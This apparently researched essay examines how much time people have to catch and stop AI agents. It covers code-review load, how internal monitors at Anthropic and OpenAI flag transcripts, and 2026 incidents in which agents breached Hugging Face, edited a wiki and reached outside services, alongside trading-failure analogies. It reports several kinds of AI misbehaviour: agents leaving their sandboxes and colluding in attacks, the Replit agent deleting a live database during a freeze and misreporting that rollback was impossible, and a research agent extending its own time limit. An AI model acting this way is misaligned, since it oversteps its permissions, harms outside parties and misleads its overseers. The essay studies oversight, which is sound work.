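Those 48 minutes measure how long the agent is idle, whatever the person is doing, so they shouldn't be counted as review time. Idle time was similarly high in SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington collection of recorded sessions with Claude and OpenAI's Codex, where agents waited for people during about 90% of session time with Claude and 94% with Codex. But the median wait before the user's next message was only about 86 seconds. Between 70% and 80% of waits ended within five minutes, and these short waits made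 up less than 3% of the idle time. About 90% of the idle time came from waits of more than an hour, the longest of which ended when somebody resumed a session after 31 days. Most of that time was probably meetings, nights and work people had set aside. Anthropic's employees may divide their time differently, but the same caution applies to their 80%.

Some of the waiting also happens because the person is busy with other agents. If someone divides an hour equally among ten sessions, each gets six minutes of attention. If a session is idle for 48 minutes of that hour, at most six of those minutes can be review, and the session spends the other 42 in a queue.

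Press accounts of the Anthropic study support this explanation. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, human attention has become a major limitation at the company, and by August the agents that employees direct were working six times as many hours as the employees. Setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* puts the ratio of agent hours to human hours in Anthropic's research organisations at 19 to one. Inc. Russia reports that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produce in a day.

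### One second per action

Suppose one person watches ten agents and each agent takes an action every ten seconds. Together they take one action per second, so the person has one second to review each one, a quarter of the time Boeing's engineers allowed a pilot.

The pilot's four seconds were for responding to a single failure, whereas the one second is an average over a stream of mostly harmless actions. A bad edit in a branch can also be reversed long after the second has passed, so the one second isn't a deadline. But it does limit how much the person can check, because anyone who spends a minute studying one action misses the next sixty.

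Agents that ask for input less often don't give the person more time to review each action. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that Claude Code generally took around 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier. With ten agents working at the assumed speed, the person would get a request every 20 seconds instead of every ten. But each request would follow twice as many unchecked actions, so the person would still have one second to review each action.

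The person gains time only by ignoring most of the actions. Ten agents at this speed take 3,600 actions an hour, of which about 29 would be irreversible at Anthropic's rate of 0.8%. Someone who looked only at those would have about two minutes for each, but would need a way to pick them out without reading the other 3,571.

Software companies now use classifiers, models that sort actions by risk, to do some of this review. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, lets many commands through because they are on a list of permitted commands or run in a sandbox, an isolated environment. Its classifier checks the rest and blocks about 4% of them. The agent can then often find a safer way to do the same thing, and only about 7% of chats are interrupted at all. These figures come from Cursor itself and measure how often the software interrupts users, not how many harmful actions it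 lets through.

### Reviewing the finished change

Code review saves attention more simply, because the reviewer looks only at the end product. If each of the ten agents works for an hour and then opens one pull request, the reviewer has six minutes for each request. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 360 actions in that hour, so the reviewer still has only one second per action.

But the reviewer no longer has to follow the agent's actions, many of which left nothing in the code because they consisted of reading files, running tests or trying something that failed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median AI-authored pull request at one software company changed 66 lines. Six minutes would give a reviewer more than five seconds per line. The change is harmless while it stays in its branch, so a reviewer who needs an hour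 can take one if the company accepts a longer queue.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and finds that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of those about how to do it. A reviewer who sees only the result therefore knows least about the agent's decisions on how to reach it.

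In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe a computational biology laboratory they observed, where a team runs agents on research tasks and examines the outputs and logs afterwards. Some tasks looked complete until closer review showed that the agent had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. They also recount a test of the AI Scientist, a research system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments ran over their time limit, the system edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A reviewer would have to read the code, not only the experimental results, to see that edit.

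Some of an agent's actions don't appear in a pull request. The proposed code can look perfect even if the agent sent a message or deleted a file on a server while it worked. To discover such actions, somebody has to examine a record of what the agent did, as AI companies do with the agents they run internally.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

He and colleagues studied a mid-sized seller of business software that paid for AI coding tools without limits on use. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate the effect of AI, they compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using it, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in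 those months.

The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2 a month. He et al. attribute only part of this increase to AI. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Because developers chose when to start using AI, the researchers are more confident that it raised output than they are about the size of the effect.

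The company's total volume rose to 3.1 times the baseline while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
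| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests grew so much. Multiplying the percentages by that growth gives rough counts. Pull requests with a written human comment rose to about 1.7 times their earlier number, while those without one rose fourfold and those that no person reviewed rose ninefold.

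Reviewers did not lack calendar time. Among merged pull requests with a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours or so from first commit (the first saved piece of work) to merge before the surge, about 114 hours at the 2025 peak, and 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by letting more changes bypass human review, and late in the study it began to approve some of them automatically. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while approvals without comment doubled.

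Reviewers may approve a change without comment because it is good and needs none, or because they have approval fatigue. A Drexel University professor quoted by Inc. Russia warns that employees are still expected to step in when the system fails.

Other results suggest that reviewers did not approve AI-written code without checking it. After adjusting for size, AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, authors were more likely to open a bug fix, but their likelihood of opening a new feature rose by about as much, so they were not disproportionately busy with fixes.

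He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, but it is much weaker evidence that the thinner review catches as many faults as before. The merge rate depends on the same reviewers whose habits changed. A revert requires somebody to notice the problem, so a security hole that nobody has found counts as a success. The data also leave out service failures and maintainability, and the company may have applied its "created by AI" label more often to safe changes. A test with planted errors would measure review quality directly.

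Data from 224 organisations suggest that this company is not alone in reviewing code less thoroughly. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. That gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with a few prolific people than with AI-written code in general. Reviewers also left about half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024, whether or not a change showed signs of AI use. Longer code could explain part of that fall, since the same number of comments would cover more lines.

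### When the agent can reach the live database

A branch protects users only from changes that go through it. An agent with production credentials (passwords or keys to the system customers use) can also act on that system directly. A command to delete a database takes effect without a pull request, so a code reviewer has no chance to stop it.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account, he had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The freeze was only an instruction in the chat, and nothing made the agent wait for Lemkin's approval before it ran the command, so he could not have stopped the deletion however fast he reacted. He could avoid a permanent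 loss only if the data could be restored.

The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he tried one anyway and recovered the records. He therefore had more time than he had been led to believe, and the wrong diagnosis could have led him to give up on recoverable data. The Lion Air 610 crew also had a remedy available but no correct explanation of the fault.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate the development database from the live one. He also promised a mode that would let the agent plan without changing anything. With separate databases, the same command would have destroyed only the development database, and the live data would have been safe however long Lemkin took to notice.

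Anthropic gives a smaller example adapted from its incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", perhaps meaning only those on the user's machine. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic says the classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode would now block this, because the request was vague and the deletion destructive. A team could recover the branches only if somebody still had copies.

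Backups restore less slack than they seem to. Suppose a shop backs up its database at midnight and an agent deletes the database at 5 p.m. An employee notices after ten minutes and needs two hours to restore the backup. She recovers everything up to midnight, but the database's record of the next 17 hours of orders was lost the moment the command ran, so her slack for those orders was minus two hours and ten minutes. If the agent's credentials also give access to the backup storage, a second command can delete the older records.

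If the database provider hid deleted data for 72 hours before erasing it, and restoring it took two hours, the employee would have almost 70 hours to spare. The shop would be offline until she restored the data, but it would keep every order placed before the deletion.

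## Agents inside AI companies that are reviewed after they act

AI companies use their own agents to write research code, run experiments and test new models. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any time, according to company figures that Pistillo and colleagues cite. People cannot approve every step at that scale, so most agents act first and the companies review the records later. An overseer may then have days to respond, but only if someone finds the problem before the harm becomes irreversible.

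### How much of the record people see

An agent's session leaves a transcript of what the agent did and often the reasoning it wrote down. Another AI model, called a monitor, reads the transcript and flags signs of harmful or unwanted behaviour. At Anthropic, software then filters and summarises the flags, and people read a small selection of what remains. OpenAI's monitor grades its alerts by severity, and the company's safety and security teams review the more serious ones.

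OpenAI's monitor reportedly reviews the full history of a session within 30 minutes of the session ending. In its first five months, it covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare cases such as an agent coherently scheming against the company. Many of the alerts came from employees deliberately provoking bad behaviour to test the system.

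Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. People review about 50 of them, almost always within a week of the transcript's creation, and within a few days early in a model's deployment.

Those figures come from the companies. The share of agent activity that reaches a person is an estimate by Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models and the software that monitors them. For OpenAI, 1,000 alerts among tens of millions of sessions gives between 0.001% and 0.01%. Anthropic does not publish its total number of transcripts, so they worked backwards from the flags. If 100,000 flags make up 0.1% to 0.2% of all transcripts, the total is between 50 and 100 million a week. The share that people review is then between

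$$\frac{50}{100{,}000{,}000} = 0.00005\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{50}{50{,}000{,}000} = 0.0001\%,$$

or one transcript in every one to two million. This covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The percentages for the two companies are also hard to compare, because one company's sessions may be much longer than the other's transcripts. The number of cases is easier to compare. OpenAI's 1,000 alerts in five months come to about 46 a week, close to Anthropic's 50.

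No company could have people read everything. At one minute each, 50 million transcripts a week would take more than 20,000 full-time readers. Reviewing 100,000 flags at ten minutes each would take only about 420, which would be expensive but possible. The figure of 50 is therefore due to a decision to trust the automated filter as well as a shortage of human time.

Reviewing a tiny share of sessions can be enough if the monitor picks out the right ones. OpenAI says its monitor flagged every session that employees had separately reported, as well as others. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they happen to see, so the comparison can't show how many bad sessions both they and the monitor missed. Monitors may also have the same blind spots as the agents they check.

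The companies know least about the final step, human review. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic did not extensively evaluate its summaries or its human reviews, OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work, and neither company has published a test of its reviewers using planted flaws.

### Three lags between an action and its remedy

Pistillo and colleagues divide the response time in the slack formula into three lags: from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. The wait between flag and review counts as time to detect, as it did for the flagged payment that sat in a queue. The last lag includes both the time to understand and the time to act.

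The time from action to flag can be longer than OpenAI's 30 minutes because the monitor starts reviewing a session only after it ends. If an agent does something harmful ten minutes into an eight-hour session, the flag may come eight hours and twenty minutes after the action. Some activity isn't monitored, so it is never flagged. OpenAI says it monitors its frontier models in most settings, and its agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled.

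The wait for a reviewer can be even longer. Suppose an action's harm becomes irreversible after three days. A monitor flags the action after half an hour, but a person doesn't review it until six days later. The review comes three days too late, even though it meets Anthropic's usual timing of within a week.

### The training run of 20 September

On 20 September 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run contacted an outside chatbot, although it was supposed to have no access to the live internet. OpenAI published a report on the incident, and Pistillo and colleagues quote the times it gives. The monitor flagged the behaviour "within 15 minutes". A person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended about two and a half hours after that. The response therefore took about

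$$15 + 3 + 150 = 168 \text{ minutes},$$

of which the last lag made up 89%.

The delay happened because people were unsure whether to act. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, which draws on OpenAI's report, an automatic stop that staff were expecting never came, and they were then unsure whether the run was supposed to have ended. Somebody eventually stopped it by hand.

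An automatic stop can slow people down if they rely on it. When a reviewer sees an alert about a run that is still going, the alert suggests a serious problem, but the continuing run suggests that the problem wasn't serious enough to trigger the stop. Interrupting a training run is also costly, which may make people hesitate, although OpenAI did not give cost as a reason.

Some of OpenAI's alerts were misleading. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the company reviewed its records and found other agents that had reached outside services. The monitor had not given all of these cases the severity that OpenAI expected. In some, it had treated an agent's failure to get the information it requested as a sign that the agent never got out, even though its requests had reached outside services.

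OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published less than four weeks before the September incident, announced that responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If staff had received such an alert as soon as the monitor raised it and had followed this rule, the run would have stopped about 45 minutes after the agent's action, two hours sooner than it did. However, the rule may not have applied, because it covers only the most severe alerts.

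Stopping the agent sooner might have changed little. After the chatbot answered a test question, the agent sent it 18 more, which could have taken only a few minutes. If the harm was unauthorised contact with an outside service, it happened before the monitor raised the alert, so reviewers never had time to prevent it. A delay of two and a half hours would have mattered far more if the agent had been breaking into one server after another.

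### Incidents that took days or weeks to notice

In other incidents in 2026, most of the overseers' time had passed before they knew of a problem. The table's dates for Hugging Face and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) come from OpenAI, and those for the Australian portal come from Mediafax. The account of the wiki comes from Nolan (2026), *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

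| Incident | When agents acted | When their overseers noticed | When it stopped | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Online from 8 July, main breach 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | OpenAI began stopping evaluations on 19 July and shut down a remaining version of the model family on 29 July | Agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories |
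| German wiki | For about two months | OpenAI has not said | Abruptly, after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI | More than 15,000 edits to the site |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | The reported access took place on one day | An agent opened private files, but no individual's personal data |
| UK AISI tests | Tests began on 25 July | 28 July | Within about an hour of detection | 19 events outside the permitted scope, some involving real outside accounts and services |

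In July, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents should have been working separately and offline. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research and found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

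OpenAI did not know that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week after the breach, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

But OpenAI had received warnings much earlier. OpenAI's technical report describes four:

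- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and saw agents reach the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the evaluation, and the staff on call advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 4 July the agents' activity made an internal service unavailable.
- On 5 July another alert led responders to evidence that agents had gained administrator-level control of that service. OpenAI took it offline and made repairs, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

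The agents were back on the internet the day after the evaluations resumed. Staff had 14 days between the alert of 27 June and the start of the main breach, and they had already identified the right evaluation. Even if shutting it down had taken a whole day, they would have had 13 days left. The delay therefore came from a decision based on too little information. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication, which another team had seen in May.

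Stopping the evaluation in June would have prevented the breach only if OpenAI had kept the evaluation off until the agents could no longer get out. In July, OpenAI responded to an alert by briefly interrupting the evaluation and fixed the faults it had found, but the larger problem remained. OpenAI now says it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

OpenAI also took days to contain the models. It began stopping the evaluations on 19 July and had shut down all reported uses of the model family by 23 July, but six days later it found another version still in use. An organisation that runs many copies of a model can't stop them all unless it knows where each one is running.

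AISI was faster once it had noticed a problem. It was running tests in which models attacked simulated networks, and some models went beyond the scope of the tests. Its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers three days after the tests began. Staff stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity in about an hour, according to OpenAI (2026). Detection took at most three days, because the first unauthorised action may have come well after the tests began. Two of the 19 events involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved models from another company.

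The agents edited the wiki, a largely dormant German site about programming, in public for two months, averaging about one edit every six minutes. The site's moderators began deleting their pages in June. Independent researchers called the Nightingale collective found that the activity ended after the visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and inferred that employees had discovered it and shut the agents down. Without a date for that discovery, people outside OpenAI can't tell whether the company took weeks to notice the edits or noticed them early and took weeks to stop them.

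### The people affected learn later still

The three lags end when the company has dealt with the problem internally. People outside the company may also need to act, and they can't start until someone tells them.

In the Australian case, OpenAI took 54 days to find the unauthorised access and another 30 to inform the government, a total of 84 days. Nobody can undo the reading of a private file, so the slack for that harm was negative whatever OpenAI did. But a government that hears of an intrusion within a day can check what else the intruder reached, close the security gap and warn anyone at risk. The 30 days OpenAI took to inform the government delayed those steps, even though the monitoring had already found the access.

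AISI identified its incident on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August. In the wiki case, OpenAI confirmed what had happened only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees. Nolan notes that the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models within 15 days, or within two days for the most serious ones. The European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki but would not say when.

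By contrast, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day it found the stolen credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Hugging Face had noticed the attack, begun its defence and told the public before OpenAI knew that it was the source.

Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Pistillo and colleagues cite a Reuters report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies. On 29 July, Irregular, a firm that tests models for AI developers, told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had broken into a real website during a test. The test's fictional target had the same name as a real domain, and a configuration error had connected the test to the internet.

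The list is probably far from complete. Mediafax reports that OpenAI has notified dozens of outside organisations about agents that got past security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems, and that OpenAI's search through past activity will take several months. The known detection lags may be shorter than the typical ones, because they leave out incidents that nobody has found yet. Most of the timings also come from OpenAI itself. METR and Redwood's investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, so it did not examine how OpenAI responded to the alerts before and after that week.

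### Weeks without an alarm

The 737 MAX crews felt that something was wrong within moments of takeoff, but competing warnings made the cause hard to identify. OpenAI's staff had far more time than the pilots, but they could not use it because for 54 days they did not know there was a problem involving the Medicare portal.

The time before detection is also a different kind of delay from the time pilots lose to a confusing alarm. An overseer who has no alert hasn't started working on the problem, while the pilots are already trying to understand the fault, and better training or a clearer display can help them do that faster.

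The Hugging Face alerts of 27 June and 5 July were closer to the pilots' situation, because staff had evidence of a fault and explained it too narrowly. But staff could have stopped the evaluation and taken as long as they needed to study it, so time pressure explains their mistake much less than it explains the pilots'.

The pilots also had a strong reason to treat every warning as urgent, since they were on board. The agents' incidents did more direct harm to others than to the agents' overseers. Hugging Face had to secure its servers, and the wiki's volunteers had to delete the pages. An employee who leaves a suspicious evaluation running may save the company money while somebody else bears the risk, which is a reason to set the stopping rule before an alert arrives.

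### Five thousand flags at once

A company that detects problems quickly can still have too few people to deal with them. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags, all of which need human review, at a company whose staff review about 50 transcripts a week. Clearing them would take

$$\frac{5{,}000}{50} = 100 \text{ weeks},$$

or nearly two years. Even that assumes that the reviewers set everything else aside. If the usual 50 cases keep arriving each week and take priority, the staff will never reach the 5,000. In the meantime the agents can go on acting and produce more flags.

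Pistillo and colleagues add that reviewers, and the company as a whole, could plausibly speed up in an emergency, though perhaps not enough to keep pace. This matters because Anthropic's staff now review 50 a week, which may be far below the number they could manage. If each review took half an hour, 5,000 would take 2,500 hours. A hundred people could finish in 25 working hours each, though finding that many people who understand the transcripts could be harder than finding the time.

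The example also leaves out the automated filter. Anthropic's monitors already raise 100,000 flags a week, so 5,000 more would add only 5%. If the filter passed on its usual one in 2,000, people would see two or three of the extra flags. No backlog would form, but the reviewers might not notice the surge.

Flags from one incident may well share a cause, in which case a single decision can deal with them all. During the Hugging Face incident, staff did not need to read the 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged to stop the evaluation. The response time for such a surge depends mainly on how quickly staff see that the flags are related and whether they can stop all the agents at once. OpenAI is developing tools that would let responders halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task.

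A surge in flags is hardest to handle when the flags have many separate causes, or when staff can't tell whether they do. Staff must then either stop a large amount of legitimate work or let some of the agents continue unreviewed. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to measure the full time from action to remedy, so that governments can treat a sudden increase in that time as a sign that reviewers are overwhelmed.

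### Wider monitoring, faster blocking and pauses

OpenAI's main reply to the Hugging Face incident is that it was not monitoring the evaluations involved, although it was monitoring most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs. It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, use tools in evaluations or in training by trial and error. For models in the class of Astra, its newer and more capable system, it requires monitoring for all tool use.

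According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If staff had then taken as long to stop the agents as they did in September, they would have stopped them more than 21 hours before the breach. The alert would have made no difference if staff had decided, as they did on 27 June, that the evaluation could continue.

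The claim also needs some caution because OpenAI used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. A monitor is likely to do well on an incident its developers studied to improve it. The September flag, raised within 15 minutes, is better evidence because the incident was new, though OpenAI then found similar cases that the monitor had underrated. Future models may be harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, and Nolan reports that in OpenAI's tests Astra's reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

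Some checks happen before the agent acts. In OpenAI's auto-review system, a second model examines commands that need extra permissions and either blocks a risky one or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face session that OpenAI tested. Such a block removes the detection lag for the actions it catches. Pistillo and colleagues point out that these monitors generally stop one action at a time, so the agent can keep looking for another way. More aggressive blocking could end those attempts but would probably slow the agent down.

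Anthropic is considering a return to human approval for some decisions as its agents take over more of its research, but it has not said which ones.

Pauses give people more time than any of these measures. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training and put its largest planned run on hold. After the September incident, it paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. According to Business Standard, it will not resume training the model involved. While the agents are off, they can't do more damage, so staff can take weeks to diagnose the problem. But a pause can't help with anything the agents did before someone found the problem.

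OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to shut agents down without waiting for a person. As a step towards this, it is working on a way to end evaluations when the staff it has paged don't answer within a short time. People would then investigate after the stop, when a slow answer delays research but allows no further harm. Such a system has to be selective. Anthropic's 100,000 flags a week amount to about ten a minute, and a company that stopped work for each one would get little research done. The system also has to be reliable, and the automatic stop on 20 September failed when staff were counting on it.

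## Trading systems that lose money faster than people can diagnose the fault

OpenAI's staff could have shut down a suspicious evaluation and then studied it for weeks. A trading firm can also shut down a faulty system, but every trade the system has already made is a contract with somebody else. Knight Capital's losses in 2012 and the Flash Crash of 2010 show how quickly such trades can do damage. The programs followed fixed instructions and were not AI agents, but an agent placing orders through similar software would leave its overseers just as little time.

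### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, an order router called SMARS, took in large "parent" orders, split them into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, later traced the fault through several years of changes to the router. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013):

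1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the router's servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once a parent order was complete. Nobody tested Power Peg again.
3. From 27 July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
4. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. On 1 August, orders with that flag started the old function on the eighth server.

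Without the counter, the server kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, an average of

$$\frac{\$460 \text{ million}}{45 \text{ minutes}} \approx \$10.2 \text{ million per minute},$$

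or about $170,000 per second. The true rate varied, and the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed the positions. But on this average, a manager who took five minutes to confirm that the problem was real would have added about $51 million to the bill.

### The warnings before the market opened

Knight had more time to find the fault before trading began than during it. At 8:01 a.m. an internal system started sending emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of employees before the market opened at 9:30. If an engineer had read the first one immediately and needed an hour to trace the error and take the server offline, the slack would have been

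$$89 - 60 = +29 \text{ minutes}.$$

The hour is a guess, and an engineer might have needed longer to understand an error in a function that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier. But nobody acted on the emails. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and its staff generally didn't review such messages when they arrived. So the 89 minutes passed without anyone starting on the problem, much as weeks passed before OpenAI found some of its agents' intrusions.

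The fault would have been even easier to catch in the days before 1 August. According to the SEC, a simple second check of the installation could have revealed the missed server and prevented the whole episode. The person checking could have compared the eight servers before any losses began.

### Forty-five minutes of diagnosis

As soon as the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in one of Knight's accounts. The account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. The monitoring screen was little help because it didn't show each account's limits, raised no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

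Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. This made the problem worse, because those servers still held the Power Peg code and further customer orders activated it there too.

The staff could have stopped the losses without knowing the cause by disconnecting the router from the market. But Knight had no procedures for when to do so, and the SEC concluded that staff needed clear guidance. Without it, the decision was hard because the router usually handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, and a false alarm would have interrupted a lot of legitimate business. If Knight had told staff to disconnect after two minutes of unexplained trading, the loss at the average rate would have been about $20 million.

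An automatic limit could have blocked the orders much sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the positions in that account but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions added up to $6.65 billion after 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million per second. At that rate, they would have passed the limit in less than a second.

### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

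Knight's fault was inside one company, but in the Flash Crash the programs of many firms reacted to one another. Staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator, took almost five months to explain why prices had collapsed. Their joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), came out on 30 September.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, according to the findings quoted in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010). An E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The company was hedging shares it owned, and it used a program to sell the contracts. The program's target was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

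That instruction made the program sell faster as trading volume rose. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, it would aim to sell 900 in the next. If high-speed traders then raised volume to 30,000 contracts a minute by trading the same ones back and forth, it would aim to sell 2,700, even though no new long-term buyers had arrived. High-speed traders absorbed the selling for about nine minutes, then began selling aggressively themselves.

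The E-Mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, according to findings quoted by Drum (2010). At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, according to CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner. CME Group's testimony adds that the market reopened at about 1,056.5 and rose almost 4%, to 1,097, within three minutes.

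### What the five-second halt did

The halt interrupted the fall without anyone having to understand it first. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back and prices stabilised. The halt lasted five seconds, one second longer than Boeing had allowed a pilot to respond to a single failure, and few people could have done much in that time. But trading programs could act within it, and their operators could do more once prices had steadied.

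CME Group says the pause led to the rally. The timing fits, but one event can't show what would have happened without the pause. Prices had just fallen steeply, and cheap contracts might have attracted buyers anyway. CME Group also had an interest in showing that its safeguard worked.

The halt did not stop the selling program either. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund company had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and that its program ran until 2:51. If it sold the remaining 40,000 in those six minutes, its average rate rose from about 2,700 contracts a minute to about 6,700 while the market was recovering. Prices therefore depended on how many buyers there were as well as on the program.

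The halt in futures trading didn't protect traders in individual shares either. FOW dates a second shortage of buyers to 2:45, around the time the futures market paused. Some share orders went through at prices as low as a penny because there were no realistic bids.

### Pauses and limits that don't wait for a person

Regulators have since required or encouraged several protections against this kind of failure. They affect different parts of the slack calculation:

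| Protection | What it changes | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Price band or trading pause | Delays or prevents further trades at extreme prices | Decide what to do before trading resumes |
| Pre-trade limit | Blocks an order before it reaches the exchange | Set the limit in advance |
| Five-second alert | Shortens the time to detect | Understand the alert and act |
| Kill function | Shortens the time to act | Decide to use it, unless software does |

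After the Flash Crash, the SEC worked with exchanges to pause trading in a share whose price had moved too far. In 2012 it approved a plan that added price bands. Exchanges would not execute trades outside a range around the share's recent average price, and would pause trading for five minutes if the price stayed at the edge of the range for 15 seconds. After the crash, the law firm Deeth Williams Wall wrote that a five-minute pause instead of a five-second one should give buyers time to catch up with a rapid sale, but that some people doubted it would be enough.

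Five minutes is long enough for a person to decide whether to switch off a program, but Knight's staff were still looking for the cause after 45 minutes. Price bands also would not have stopped many of Knight's trades. The SEC found that Knight's trading contributed to price moves of more than 5% in 75 of the 154 stocks, so in many of the others the router was probably buying and selling unwanted shares at fairly normal prices.

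Pre-trade limits work better against such a fault because they can cap the number of orders a firm sends, whatever the price. In November 2010, the SEC had adopted a rule requiring brokers with direct access to exchanges to block erroneous orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits. Knight was already subject to the rule, and its compliance department had concluded that the firm complied, after a review that did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement case under the rule.

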